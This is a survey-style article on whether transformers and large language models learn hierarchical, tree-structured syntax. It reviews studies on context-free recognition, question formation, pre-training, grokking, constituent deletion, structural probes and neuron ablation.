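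None of the trained models had to handle sentences of unlimited length. Recognising a context-free language means deciding, for a string of any length, whether the language's grammar could have produced it. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for every context-free language. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that two additions remove this limit. Looping runs the same block of layers repeatedly, and padding adds blank symbols to the input as working space.

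| Kind of language | Loops for a string of length N | Padding symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any context-free language | Order of log N | Order of N⁶ |
| At most one parse per string | Order of (log N)² | Order of N³ |
| At most one parse, and at most one non-word symbol per rule | Order of log N | Order of N² |

Ignoring constant factors, N⁶ is about 244 million for a 25-word sentence, and N³ is 15,625. Ambiguity makes the general case so resource-intensive.

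Jerad and colleagues' method needs few loops because it cuts the tree near its middle, then cuts each piece in the same way, trying all the possible cuts in parallel. A right-branching sentence of 25 words takes about five rounds. The inside pass would take 24, because it works from the bottom up through spans of 2, 3 and so on up to 25 words. The first cut produces an ordinary constituent, such as "the dogs that do wait", and a constituent with a gap, such as "my walrus does move [noun phrase]". A transformer that parsed like this would use the parse tree throughout, but many of its intermediate results would describe pieces with gaps, which a tree-structured network never represents.

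In Jerad and colleagues' experiments, looped and padded transformers were also four to eight points more accurate than fixed-depth ones on the harder languages. The theorem concerns what transformers could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find.

For sentences with limited nesting, ordinary layers are enough. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs transformers for grammars without recursion. These transformers do build constituents from the bottom up, and their number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar. Limited depth is a reasonable assumption for English, since people rarely nest clauses deeply. However, the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of tree shapes. In Parley's grammar, adding a fourth level would increase the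 number of tree shapes from 1,872 to about 6.6 billion, although the theorem doesn't cover this grammar because it lets the same symbol have either two or three parts. A trained transformer that handles varied sentences must share neurons between tree shapes in a way that this design does not.

### Could the probes and attention patterns mislead?

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Liu and colleagues show that attention patterns can easily suggest the wrong procedure. They studied strings of matched brackets, such as "[ ]", which the textbook method handles by keeping the open brackets on a stack. Earlier researchers had reported attention heads that seemed to follow this method by attending to the last bracket still open.

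Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with uniform attention. In their analysis, the first layer records the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer can then add up everything so far, provided that each matched pair cancels out. After "[", the contributions of the two round brackets cancel, and what remains shows that a square bracket is still open. The attention weights are the same for every string, so inspecting them reveals none of this. The models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention were more than 99% accurate.

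Ordinary training did not favour the stack pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points, on strings with two types of bracket and at most four levels of nesting. The models were at least 97% accurate on new strings of the lengths seen in training, but their attention patterns differed from one another by an average of 2.20, on a measure where purely random patterns would differ by 2.85. The difference fell to 0.24 only when the researchers fixed the output of the first layer.

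Wen and colleagues' warning about attention seems to apply to grammars harder than brackets, since Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed-attention model succeeded on those too. Allen-Zhu and Li had suggested that results on brackets might not carry over to their own grammars, because a program can pair brackets as soon as it reads them but can't settle the grouping in their grammars until much later.

The objection has less force against the other evidence. Wen and colleagues aim it at methods that inspect one part of a model at a time, and say it doesn't rule out interpretable patterns or conflict with attempts to trace whole circuits. Neither tree projection nor Garnier-Brun and colleagues' comparison of accuracy on cut trees relies on attention. Probes also avoid the problem with attention, but they may detect a constituent that the model stores without using. A more decisive experiment would change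 the stored symbol for one constituent and check whether the predictions change as the grammar requires.

Testing models on longer strings is another way to tell procedures apart. Wen and colleagues trained their models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets and tested them on strings of 400 to 500. A model that had learned a general method would do equally well on both, but accuracy on the long strings was far from perfect. Accuracy improved when they added a training penalty for matched pairs that did not cancel out. The models had learned a procedure that worked at the training lengths, and their scores at those lengths did not show that it would fail on longer strings.

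## Does pre-training on ordinary text create a preference for hierarchical rules?

Petty and Frank's transformers learned the linear rule from ambiguous examples, but they had been trained on no other English. A model pre-trained on billions of words of ordinary text might treat the same examples differently. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) tested four pre-trained models, and all of them followed the hierarchical rule more than half the time.

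### Fine-tuning on ambiguous examples

The four models were T5 and BART, which were pre-trained on English, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. All four have an encoder and a decoder, and were pre-trained to restore text with pieces missing. The version of T5 used has about 220 million parameters, and the versions of BART and mBART are similar in size.

Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned these models (trained them further) on questions and passives in English and German. As in the earlier studies, half of the examples were sentences to copy, and the rest fitted both rules. The table shows how often the models moved the right auxiliary or noun to the front on the generalisation sets.

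| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |
| mT5 with random weights, best result | 50% | 44% | 25% | 50% |

The transformers trained from scratch had only one layer, but their size does not explain their failure, because the much larger mT5 also failed without pre-training (last row). Mueller and colleagues replaced mT5's weights with random numbers and trained it on the task for up to 500 passes through the data, or about 390,000 steps. It never did better than 50% on questions, which is what a model would get by picking one of the sentence's two auxiliaries at random. Pre-training therefore gave mT5 something that size and long training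 on the task did not.

T5 and mT5 also got the whole output right nearly every time, except on German passives. This makes the result more convincing than results from studies that scored only the first word.

### What the models had already read

The models may have produced these results because they had learned what English questions look like during pre-training, not because they had a general preference for hierarchical rules. The pre-training text, unlike the fine-tuning examples, was unambiguous.

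Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's pre-training text for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 such pairs, none of which distinguished the two rules. They estimated that all of mT5's English pre-training text contained about two pairs that did.

But a question can be informative without its matching statement. "Has the man who hasn't paid left?" shows that an auxiliary can stay inside the relative clause while another comes first. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* finds direct evidence for the hierarchical question rule in about 0.2% of the sentences in a corpus modelled on what children hear and read. Mueller and colleagues estimate that mT5 read about 3.8 billion English sentences. Even at a tenth of the 0.2% rate, about 750,000 of those would have been informative.

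Mueller and colleagues accept that the models had probably seen the relevant structures. They doubt that the models were just imitating those structures, because some errors were ungrammatical in ways that ordinary text would not teach. For example, a model might put the main auxiliary at the front but also leave it in its original place.

A further experiment gives better evidence that mT5 used sentence structure. Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned it on English questions, along with German sentences to copy, and then asked for German questions. Although mT5 had seen no German examples of the task, it almost always copied the main auxiliary to the front, but it almost never deleted the original. When they did the same with passives, mT5 moved the correct noun phrase but followed the English steps, inserting "was" and "by" into German sentences. It seems to have learned a series of operations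 on phrases that it could apply to the corresponding phrases in German.

mT5 had read both languages during pre-training, which may be why this worked. Yamaguchi and colleagues found much weaker transfer when a small model learned one language after another. In their two-round experiment on verb agreement, the second round was always English text without decisive sentences. When the first round was in German, Russian or Japanese instead of English, the gain from its decisive sentences on artificial English test pairs shrank from 5.5 points to 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. On pairs from natural text, only the English gain was clear.

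The gain also depended on shared vocabulary. It fell from 5.5 points to 0.8 when Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every English word piece a new code in the second round, so that the model had to relearn each one's vector. Keeping the old codes for just 1,000 word pieces restored the gain. The transformer layers were frozen during the second round, so they kept anything they had learned about hierarchy, but the model could hardly use it with the new codes. The preference seems to be tied to familiar vocabulary, at least in a model this small.

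### Depth and the kind of text

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, looked for the features of pre-training that create a preference for hierarchical rules. They began with variants of T5, all pre-trained on about 34 billion words of web text, and fine-tuned them on the English questions and passives.

Larger models tended to do better, but the number of layers mattered more than the total number of parameters. Mueller and Linzen fitted lines to whole-output accuracy against parameter count, with both scaled to the same range. The slope was 0.70 for adding layers, 0.25 for widening the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes words separately, and 0.13 for lengthening the word vectors. A model with four layers in each half had more parameters than a 12-layer model, but did only about as well on questions and significantly worse on passives.

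They suggest that each layer might combine constituents into larger ones, which would explain why depth helps. This would fit tree-like computation, but they did not examine the models' vectors. Extra layers could also help with any other multi-step procedure.

Mueller and Linzen then pre-trained their own models on two small collections of text. One had 5 million words of child-directed speech, which is what adults say to children, from a database called CHILDES. The other had about 10 million words of Wikipedia. After fine-tuning, the models chose the main auxiliary this often:

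| Layers in each half | Child-directed speech | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Child-directed speech did better at every depth, with half as many words. Among larger collections, models needed about 100 million words of web text or Simple English Wikipedia, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia, to get well over half of the questions right. Adding the child-directed speech to 100 million words of web text didn't help. Accuracy fell from 67% to 60%, which Mueller and Linzen don't consider a significant change.

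These amounts are rough. The eight-layer design scored 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia but 27% after 100 million, and it is hard to see why more of the same kind of text would hurt. Mueller and Linzen pre-trained each model once and repeated only the fine-tuning, so some of the differences may be due to chance in pre-training.

They suggest that simpler text helps because common words recur in many contexts and short sentences have clearer structure. This can be reconciled with Qin and colleagues' finding that models need complex, centre-embedded sentences to learn the hierarchical question rule, because the fine-tuning data included such sentences among those to be copied. Perhaps the models learned word classes and basic phrases from simple text, then learned to handle nested clauses from the copied sentences.

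### Models trained only on child-directed speech

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) also used CHILDES but got nearly the opposite result. They trained four-layer transformers, with ten random seeds, to predict the next word in about 8.5 million words of speech to children.

In their first test, the models chose among six possible questions for a statement such as "the dog who has seen a boy did try". The questions differed in which auxiliary came first and which one, if any, was missing from its original place. The models most often preferred "has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first auxiliary at the front but deletes the main one. Two of the six put the main auxiliary first and kept the other one in place. The transformers preferred one of these two 27% of the time, less than the 33% expected by chance.

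In the second test, Yedetore and colleagues trained the models further on 10,870 statements and questions from the same database. The transformers then got 93% of new questions from the database entirely right. But on sentences that distinguished the rules, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Learning to predict words beforehand made them slightly less likely to follow the hierarchical rule. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they tended to start the question with the same one regardless of its position in the statement, so neither rule fully describes what they learned.

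Several differences could explain why Mueller and Linzen's models did so much better than Yedetore and colleagues' models. Mueller and Linzen's models were deeper and learned to fill in missing passages rather than predict the next word. They also learned the question task from 100,000 artificial examples, which included copied sentences with relative clauses on the subject. Yedetore and colleagues' models had no copying examples. This difference may matter most, because Qin and colleagues' models never learned the hierarchical question rule without such examples. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on both datasets would help test this.

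*A Unified Assessment* also found little success with small amounts of text. Its transformers gave a grammatical question a higher probability than an ungrammatical one 52–56% of the time after training on 10 to 100 million words of text like what children encounter, and 59–61% of the time after the same amount of Wikipedia. (The paper's table of accuracies contradicts its discussion, which describes the child-level text as better for questions.) A much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four scored between 47% and 61%, so the transformers' results are not good evidence of a hierarchical rule. GPT-2, which has the same design as the larger of these transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79%.

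Children also have information that isn't in the words, such as what a sentence is about. *A Unified Assessment* lists a 2024 study by Yedetore and Kim, which added information about meaning to training, among those that improved question formation. If meaning helps, the failure of models trained on words alone does not show that learners need a built-in preference for hierarchy.

### Inferring the rule from a prompt

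Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Mueller, Webson and colleagues used this ability to test ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023). They gave each model up to eight ambiguous examples of question formation or tense inflection, followed by a new sentence.

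All the models except GPT-3 and one version of GPT-3.5 could do the task on familiar sentence types. On sentences that distinguished the rules, the models' accuracy varied widely, and size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters and a lot of computer code in its training data, did better on questions than Llama 2 with 70 billion. The GPT-3.5 model pre-trained on a large amount of code also beat the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

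Code has explicit nesting, so it might teach a model to look for hierarchy. But the models also differed in other ways. For instance, the CodeLlama version had extra training on following instructions that the Llama 2 version lacked. Mueller and colleagues also found that a GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback generalised worse than similar models trained on human demonstrations, although they call this finding preliminary.

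They also tried prompts that explained the structure of each example by identifying its subject and main verb. On questions, this tended to improve accuracy on familiar types but not on the decisive sentences. The errors did not always follow the linear rule. When the GPT-3.5 model trained on code made a mistake, it had usually moved the auxiliary without "not", wherever that was in the sentence.

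These models are now several generations old. The newer GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of sentence pair in *A Unified Assessment*, including questions with object relative clauses, where the small transformers stayed near chance. This shows that it can recognise the right question, but not which rule it would infer from ambiguous examples. Repeating the prompt test would give results that are hard to interpret, because a capable model could recognise the task as forming English questions and ignore the ambiguity, so an unfamiliar transformation would be a better test.

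### Does grammar appear suddenly in pre-training?

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) followed BERT through its pre-training on books and Wikipedia, measuring how well its attention heads matched grammatical links between words, such as the one between "red" and "apples". Some heads specialise in one kind of link, a pattern Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention structure.

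The pattern appeared abruptly in all three training runs, as the loss began to fall steeply at around 20,000 steps. Soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling, accuracy on the BLiMP grammar tests started to rise sharply. To find out whether the attention pattern contributed to this improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

```
loss = word-prediction loss + λ · sum of attention between grammatically linked words
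```

For each linked pair, the sum uses the highest attention weight that any head gives to the link. A positive λ penalises attention along grammatical links, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Syntactic attention | Word-prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
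| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither the attention pattern nor the sharp rise in grammar scores appeared. Overall damage to the model probably doesn't fully explain this, because rewarding syntactic attention hurt word prediction more than penalizing it did, without lowering the grammar score.

The experiment suggests that syntactic attention helps BERT to learn grammar at the usual speed. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop, but that seems too strong, since the model with suppressed syntactic attention still scored 67% when guessing would give 50%. They also found no correlation across ordinary training runs between the strength of the pattern and the model's abilities. Syntactic attention links pairs of words, so the experiment doesn't show that BERT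 builds a vector for each constituent from its parts.

BERT's grammar scores rose suddenly during one of the steepest falls in the loss, whereas structural grokking happens long after the loss has levelled off.

### What "late" means when most text is seen once

Murty and colleagues' models went through their training data many times, whereas a large language model typically sees most of its pre-training text about once. This makes classic grokking hard even to define. The loss on each new passage measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on, so the model can't achieve a low loss by memorising, and there is no long period of good training results and poor results on similar new text. Text that appears many times in the corpus is an exception.

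Structural grokking could still happen, because a linear rule may predict most new sentences well. But it would be hard to recognise, because the model keeps seeing new text, including some decisive sentences. A late improvement might therefore come from new evidence rather than from a different use of what the model had already learned. In Murty and colleagues' experiments, the improvement could not have come from new evidence, because the decisive questions never appeared in training.

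In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) adapted the definition of grokking to study OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low, even if the model had not yet been trained on it. They counted grokking as a rise in benchmark scores well after the loss on related passages had levelled off. Using ten checkpoints from pre-training, they found such delays in mathematics, and the delays were longer for passages that took longer to memorise. Different groups of passages and test questions changed at different times, so the model had no single grokking phase.

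Li and colleagues grouped the test questions in a way that makes the jumps in accuracy look sharper. They sorted questions by the checkpoint from which the model kept answering them correctly, and focused on questions it eventually got right, so accuracy in each group is bound to rise around the checkpoint that defines the group. They paired passages with questions by similarity of wording and topic, and the length of the delay depends on that pairing. With only ten checkpoints, it's also hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

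They did find a change inside the model that doesn't depend on this grouping. In every layer, OLMoE sends each word through a few of its many small sub-networks. After the loss on a passage had settled, the routes for different passages became more alike, which suggests that the model was still reorganising how it processed them. Their tests covered mathematics, code and question answering, but not syntax.

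Long training doesn't guarantee a late improvement either. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a 10.6-million-parameter transformer trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps reached about 98% on familiar problems but stayed at 0% on a type left out of training.

Researchers could test whether a preference for hierarchical rules appears late in pre-training by fine-tuning checkpoints from different stages on the ambiguous question data. Mueller and Linzen did something close to this with their child-directed speech models, saving a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, and got the best results at 130,000. But those models read the same 5 million words repeatedly, and we can't tell from the best checkpoint alone whether the preference appeared before or after the loss levelled off.

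## Do large language models represent and use constituents?

To find out which rule a capable model infers for itself, researchers need a transformation it probably hasn't seen before. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2025) devised one in *Active Use of Latent Tree-structured Sentence Representation* and gave it to 372 people and five language models. Their experiment shows whether constituents affect a model's answers. Other researchers have looked inside large models to find out whether constituents also shape their internal vectors, and how the models combine words into phrases.

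### Working out what to delete

Each test gives a person or model one example and one new sentence. They read that John has a special way of speaking, and that he says "she had" for "she had an idea". They then guess what he would say for "we put some orders together". The answer "we put together" deletes the constituent "some orders", while "we put some" deletes "orders together", which is not a constituent.

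The example fits many rules. John could be leaving out the last two words, everything after the verb, or a noun phrase. Liu and colleagues always deleted a constituent in the example, but their instructions mentioned neither constituents nor deletion.

Most of the tests on language models used a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The table shows how often the deleted words formed a complete constituent, using figures from the 2024 preprint of the study, *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*. The sentences were short and had the same structure and word order in Chinese and English. The human participants were all native Chinese speakers, and those who took the English version spoke English as a second language.

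| Language of the test | People | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 93% | 87% |
| Chinese | 97% | 43% |

All four rates, even ChatGPT's 43%, are higher than random deletions would give. On more complex sentences, mostly from newspapers, the rate was often below 75%, according to the supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*. But people rarely deleted several words that did not form a constituent. Liu and colleagues told the journal's referees that this happened in only 7.3% of one set of these tests. In another 17.2%, people deleted nothing, and added or reordered words or left the sentence unchanged.

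GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 were tested on one version of the task, in which the example could show the deletion of any kind of constituent. Their results were broadly similar to ChatGPT's.

Both people and ChatGPT also inferred different rules in English than in Chinese. Suppose the example deletes the noun phrase "an idea" from "she had an idea", and the new sentence is "his father died of a heart attack". The rule could be to delete the noun phrase, "a heart attack", or to delete whatever sits directly under the verb phrase, "of a heart attack". Both people and ChatGPT more often deleted "of a heart attack" in English and only the noun phrase in Chinese. Native Chinese speakers switched to the English preference when they took the test in English.

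A rule such as "drop the last few words" can't easily explain this pattern, but the pattern may not reflect grammar alone. Deleting "of a heart attack" leaves a complete English sentence, and Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT was more inclined than people to give grammatical answers that kept the original meaning. Both people and ChatGPT were also more likely to keep the verb and preposition together when the two often occur as a pair, as in "look at".

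### Controls for word position and word properties

A model might succeed at this task by using the position of the deleted words and what kind of words they were. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a network with GPT-2's design but no pre-training. For each word, the network received a ready-made vector, which carries information about the word's meaning and grammatical class, and a second vector for its position.

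After one example, this network did not delete constituents more often than chance. It needed about 100 examples with correct answers to match ChatGPT's rate on the first set of newspaper sentences, and about 500 to match people's. On the version with all kinds of constituents, it needed about 3,000 to match people. Even then, it tended to delete the same kind of phrase in both languages, so it never reproduced the difference between English and Chinese.

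Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell real deletions from random ones. Whether the deleted string was a constituent helped the classifier more than the string's length or position did. For ChatGPT in Chinese, two measures based on grammatical links between words did about as well, but those links also form a tree.

ChatGPT's training data might have included the newspaper sentences, or even their published parses. So Liu and colleagues made up grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "the obvious summer lies on the retrieval". ChatGPT still deleted constituents more often than expected by chance, but it often refused to answer, and its success rate fell sharply. One referee took this fall as a sign that the model's use of syntax depends on particular words.

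The examples always deleted constituents, so the study doesn't show what a model would do after seeing John leave out a nonconstituent such as "orders together". A referee proposed this test, and Liu and colleagues replied that they would not necessarily expect a constituent to be deleted in that case, because people might learn to keep a constituent instead.

### Rebuilding a tree from deletions

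Different examples lead a model to delete different parts of the same sentence. Liu and colleagues used this variation to recover a whole tree. They paired each sentence with hundreds of examples for ChatGPT, or 100 for people, and counted how often each string was deleted. Then they searched for the binary tree whose constituents matched as many of the deletions as possible.

In the paper's illustration, the sentence is "John found the cat", and the deleted string is "the cat" 53% of the time, "found the cat" 44% and "John found" 3%. The tree [John [found [the cat]]] has the first two strings as constituents, so it accounts for 97% of the deletions. The tree [[John found] [the cat]] has the first and third, so it accounts for only 56%. The search uses the same kind of algorithm as an exact tree projection, with deletion counts in place of distances between vectors.

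The best trees accounted for about 80% of the deletions, for both people and ChatGPT. They also matched linguists' parses better than trees built from random deletions did, though Liu and colleagues describe the match as partial. Random deletions are an easy baseline, and always-right-branching trees would be a harder one in English, as they were for the tree projections of Murty and colleagues.

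The search returns a tree whatever the deletions are, and it pools answers from hundreds of separate prompts. A commenter on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) pointed out that recognising one constituent is different from representing a whole sentence as nested constituents. ChatGPT could pick out one phrase at a time without computing the full tree.

Another experiment in the study tested whether the constituents fit the sentence's meaning. In "the guy caught the rat with a scar", the scar belongs to the rat, so "the rat with a scar" is a constituent. In "the guy caught the rat with a trap", the guy used the trap to catch the rat, so "the rat with a trap" is not a constituent. If ChatGPT used the tree that fits the meaning, it should delete the string more often in sentences like the first. Instead, it deleted the string slightly more often in sentences like the second. Native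 English speakers showed no clear difference either, so the task may not require anyone to decide which meaning is intended.

### Are constituents already in the statistics of text?

The linguist Mark Liberman objected in Language Log's *Latent trees* that Liu and colleagues mostly ignore the old observation that a process respecting constituents leaves traces of them in the statistics of the text it produces. Algorithms have used these traces for about 70 years.

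In Liberman's example, counts of neighbouring words in about a billion words of medical text are enough to group two three-word phrases correctly. "Sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which suggests the grouping [[sickle cell] anemia]. "Rat bile" occurs 203 times and "bile duct" 22,366 times, which suggests [rat [bile duct]].

The controls don't resolve this objection. The untrained network had some information about each word, but it had never learned from running text which words tend to occur together. Its failure shows that one example is not enough without this co-occurrence information, but not that the information has to take the form of a tree. The effect of pairs like "look at" is what one would expect if word statistics matter.

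The nonsense sentences are a stronger test, because word pairs such as "obvious summer" are rare in any corpus. A model that relied only on counts of particular word pairs would struggle with them. But statistics about classes of words, such as how often an adjective precedes a noun, would still apply.

Liberman's argument is compatible with the models having constituents. It explains how they could have acquired them, and makes the result less surprising. A better control would be a simple program that groups words by their co-occurrence in a large corpus. If that program deleted constituents as often as ChatGPT does after one example, and showed the same difference between English and Chinese, the task would be weak evidence about how language models work.

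### The structural probe

The deletion study measures behaviour. To study representation, many researchers use the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It tests for a dependency tree, which links words directly instead of grouping them. In "red apples are delicious", the links are red–apples, apples–delicious and are–delicious, so "apples" and "are" are adjacent in the sentence but two links apart in the tree. The two kinds of tree are closely related because a word and everything below it in the dependency tree, such as "red apples", usually form a constituent.

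The probe defines the distance between words u and v as

```
d(u, v) = | B (h_u − h_v) |²
```

where h_u and h_v are the words' vectors at some layer and B is a matrix. Training adjusts B until the distances come as close as possible to the number of links between the words in reference trees. If this works on new sentences, the vectors contain the tree in a form that one matrix can extract.

Squaring the distance lets vectors represent a tree exactly. Suppose each link is a step of length one, at right angles to all the others. Getting from "red" to "are" takes three steps, so by Pythagoras the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of links.

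As the study by Agarwal and colleagues suggested, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the tree. Another reason for doubt is that training models on shuffled text ruins their performance on structural probing but seems to leave their performance on practical language tasks largely intact, as Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) note in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*.

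### Phases

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) uses the structural probe to look for phases, which the probe was not trained to find. In one version of generative syntax, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded, phases are the stages in which the grammar builds a sentence. Once a phase is complete, later steps can no longer reach most of its contents. Chen and Chin suggest that words inside the same completed phase should therefore have more similar vectors.

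The study tested 13 pre-trained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on 1,000 sets of three questions. The table compares the distance between the subject and verb of the inner clause ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate") with the distance in the first question.

| Question | Links in the dependency tree | Distance according to the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
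| What did she see him eat? | 1 | Baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | Longer |
| What did she think he ate? | 1 | Shorter |

All 13 models showed both differences, each in most layers. Typical changes were about 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale where one link should count as 1. A probe that recovered only the dependency tree would find no difference. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance in the second question but not the shorter one in the third. The main verb's meaning doesn't fully explain the differences either, because "expect he ate" and "expect him to eat" differed in the same way in every model.

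The results match phase theory less closely than it seems. On Chen and Chin's analysis, a phase boundary separates the subject from the verb in both the second and third questions. To explain why "he" and "ate" are closer, they assume that a larger phase containing both words pulls them together more than the boundary pushes them apart. The theory doesn't specify the relative strength of these effects, and Chen and Chin call phases one possible account. A simpler possible explanation is that only "he ate" has a subject that goes with a tensed verb.

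To test this causally, they ran a model on a question with "think", copied the vector for "think" from an early layer, and used it to replace the vector for "expect" in a matching question. The text of that question didn't change, so its inner clause still read "him to eat". If the model uses the main verb to determine what kind of clause follows, the distance between "him" and "eat" should shrink and the distance between "what" and "him" should grow. Putting the "expect" vector into the "think" question should reverse both changes.

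All four changes went the predicted way in eight of the 13 models. In 11 models, at least one direction of swapping produced both predicted changes. Swaps between verbs that take the same kind of clause, such as "think" and "believe", had no consistent effect. In Qwen3-4B, the distance between "him" and "eat" grew by 0.35, although it was predicted to shrink.

The test shows that information about the main verb changes the vectors of later words in a structured way. A model without phases might show the same changes if it uses the main verb to predict the form of the next clause. Chen and Chin leave open whether the changes affect the model's answers.

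The most interesting result for the comparison with tree-structured networks may be that the swap had any effect. In "what did she think he ate?", "he ate" is a constituent. A strict tree-structured network computes that constituent without information from "think", so changing the vector of "think" could not alter the distance between "he" and "ate", but in most of these models it did. This effect fits a procedure like inside-outside, which also sends context down to the parts of a sentence, better than it fits a purely bottom-up one.

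Behavioural evidence also counts against human-like phases. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* (Koo and Kim, 2026) tested three models on questions in which the question word belongs to a distant verb. People process such questions more easily when a clause boundary falls between the two, which linguists interpret as an intermediate stop for the question word. The models did not show this advantage, so they did not use the clause boundary the way people seem to, though their vectors might still reflect clause types.

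### Separate neurons for hierarchical and linear rules

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues linked internal components to behaviour more directly. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). Each prompt gave ten sentences labelled as right or wrong according to some grammar, and the model had to label an eleventh.

Half the grammars followed normal syntax. For example, "a woman reads a chapter" was right and "a woman reads chapter a" was wrong. The others used rules about word position that no human language is thought to have. One put "doesn't" in fifth place, so "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" was right and "a woman reads a chapter doesn't" was wrong. There were three grammars of each type in English, Italian and Japanese.

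To find the neurons that mattered, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues paired every test sentence with one that needed the opposite answer. A neuron here is one number in the output of an attention or feed-forward part of a layer. They estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer, m, would change if a neuron took its value from the paired sentence:

```
estimated effect = (rate at which m changes with z) · (z in paired sentence − z)
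```

where z is the neuron's value. This approximation avoids running the model again for every neuron. They kept the 1% of neurons with the largest effects for each grammar.

The neurons for different hierarchical grammars overlapped much more with each other than with those for linear grammars. The linear grammars shared few neurons even among themselves, so there was no sign of a single mechanism for counting positions.

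Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then disabled neurons by fixing each at its average value. Averaged over the models, disabling the hierarchical set lowered accuracy on hierarchical grammars significantly more than disabling the linear set. On linear grammars, disabling the linear set had the larger effect. Disabling the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy less or not at all. The difference between the two sets was clearest in Mistral, Llama 3.1 and the larger Qwen model. Llama 2 and the smaller Qwen model did not show it, and it appeared only sometimes in Japanese.

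Linear rules are also unfamiliar, so the hierarchical neurons might just respond to normal text. To check this, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced every English word with an invented one. Many of the neurons that mattered for hierarchical English grammars also mattered for hierarchical grammars with invented words, and disabling them lowered accuracy on those grammars too.

However, a model probably does not need hierarchy to judge sentences from the hierarchical grammars. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made the wrong sentences by swapping the last two words, which gives endings such as "chapter a". A model can reject these if it knows that "a" cannot end a sentence. With invented words, it could learn from the ten labelled examples which words should not come last. The results show that large models use partly separate neurons for ordinary word order and for position rules. A stronger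 test would use wrong sentences that a model could detect only by identifying a constituent, such as sentences with agreement errors across a relative clause.

Ahuja and colleagues found a similar division among the attention heads of a small transformer, but their two subsets of heads produced conflicting answers to the same question, whereas these sets of neurons handle different tasks.

### Merging words into constituents

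None of these experiments tests whether a model turns a phrase into a single unit. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested this in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* At a chosen layer, they merged the vectors for all the parts of a word or phrase into one vector, then ran the remaining layers on the shorter sequence. If the model already treats the phrase as a unit by that layer, merging should do little harm.

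The experiments used GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to name the word that fits a definition, give a synonym, and give a more general term, such as "animal" for "dog". The experiments included only items that the model had answered correctly before merging.

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the definition task after Aljaafari and colleagues merged the pieces into which a model splits longer words. For example, "mammal" might go from three vectors to one. "Last" means they kept only the vector of the final piece.

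| Model | Average, first layers | Average, 25% of the way | Average, 75% of the way | Last, 25% of the way | Last, 75% of the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 large (774 million) | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 88.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen (3 billion) | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 17.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 94.6 | 60.4 |

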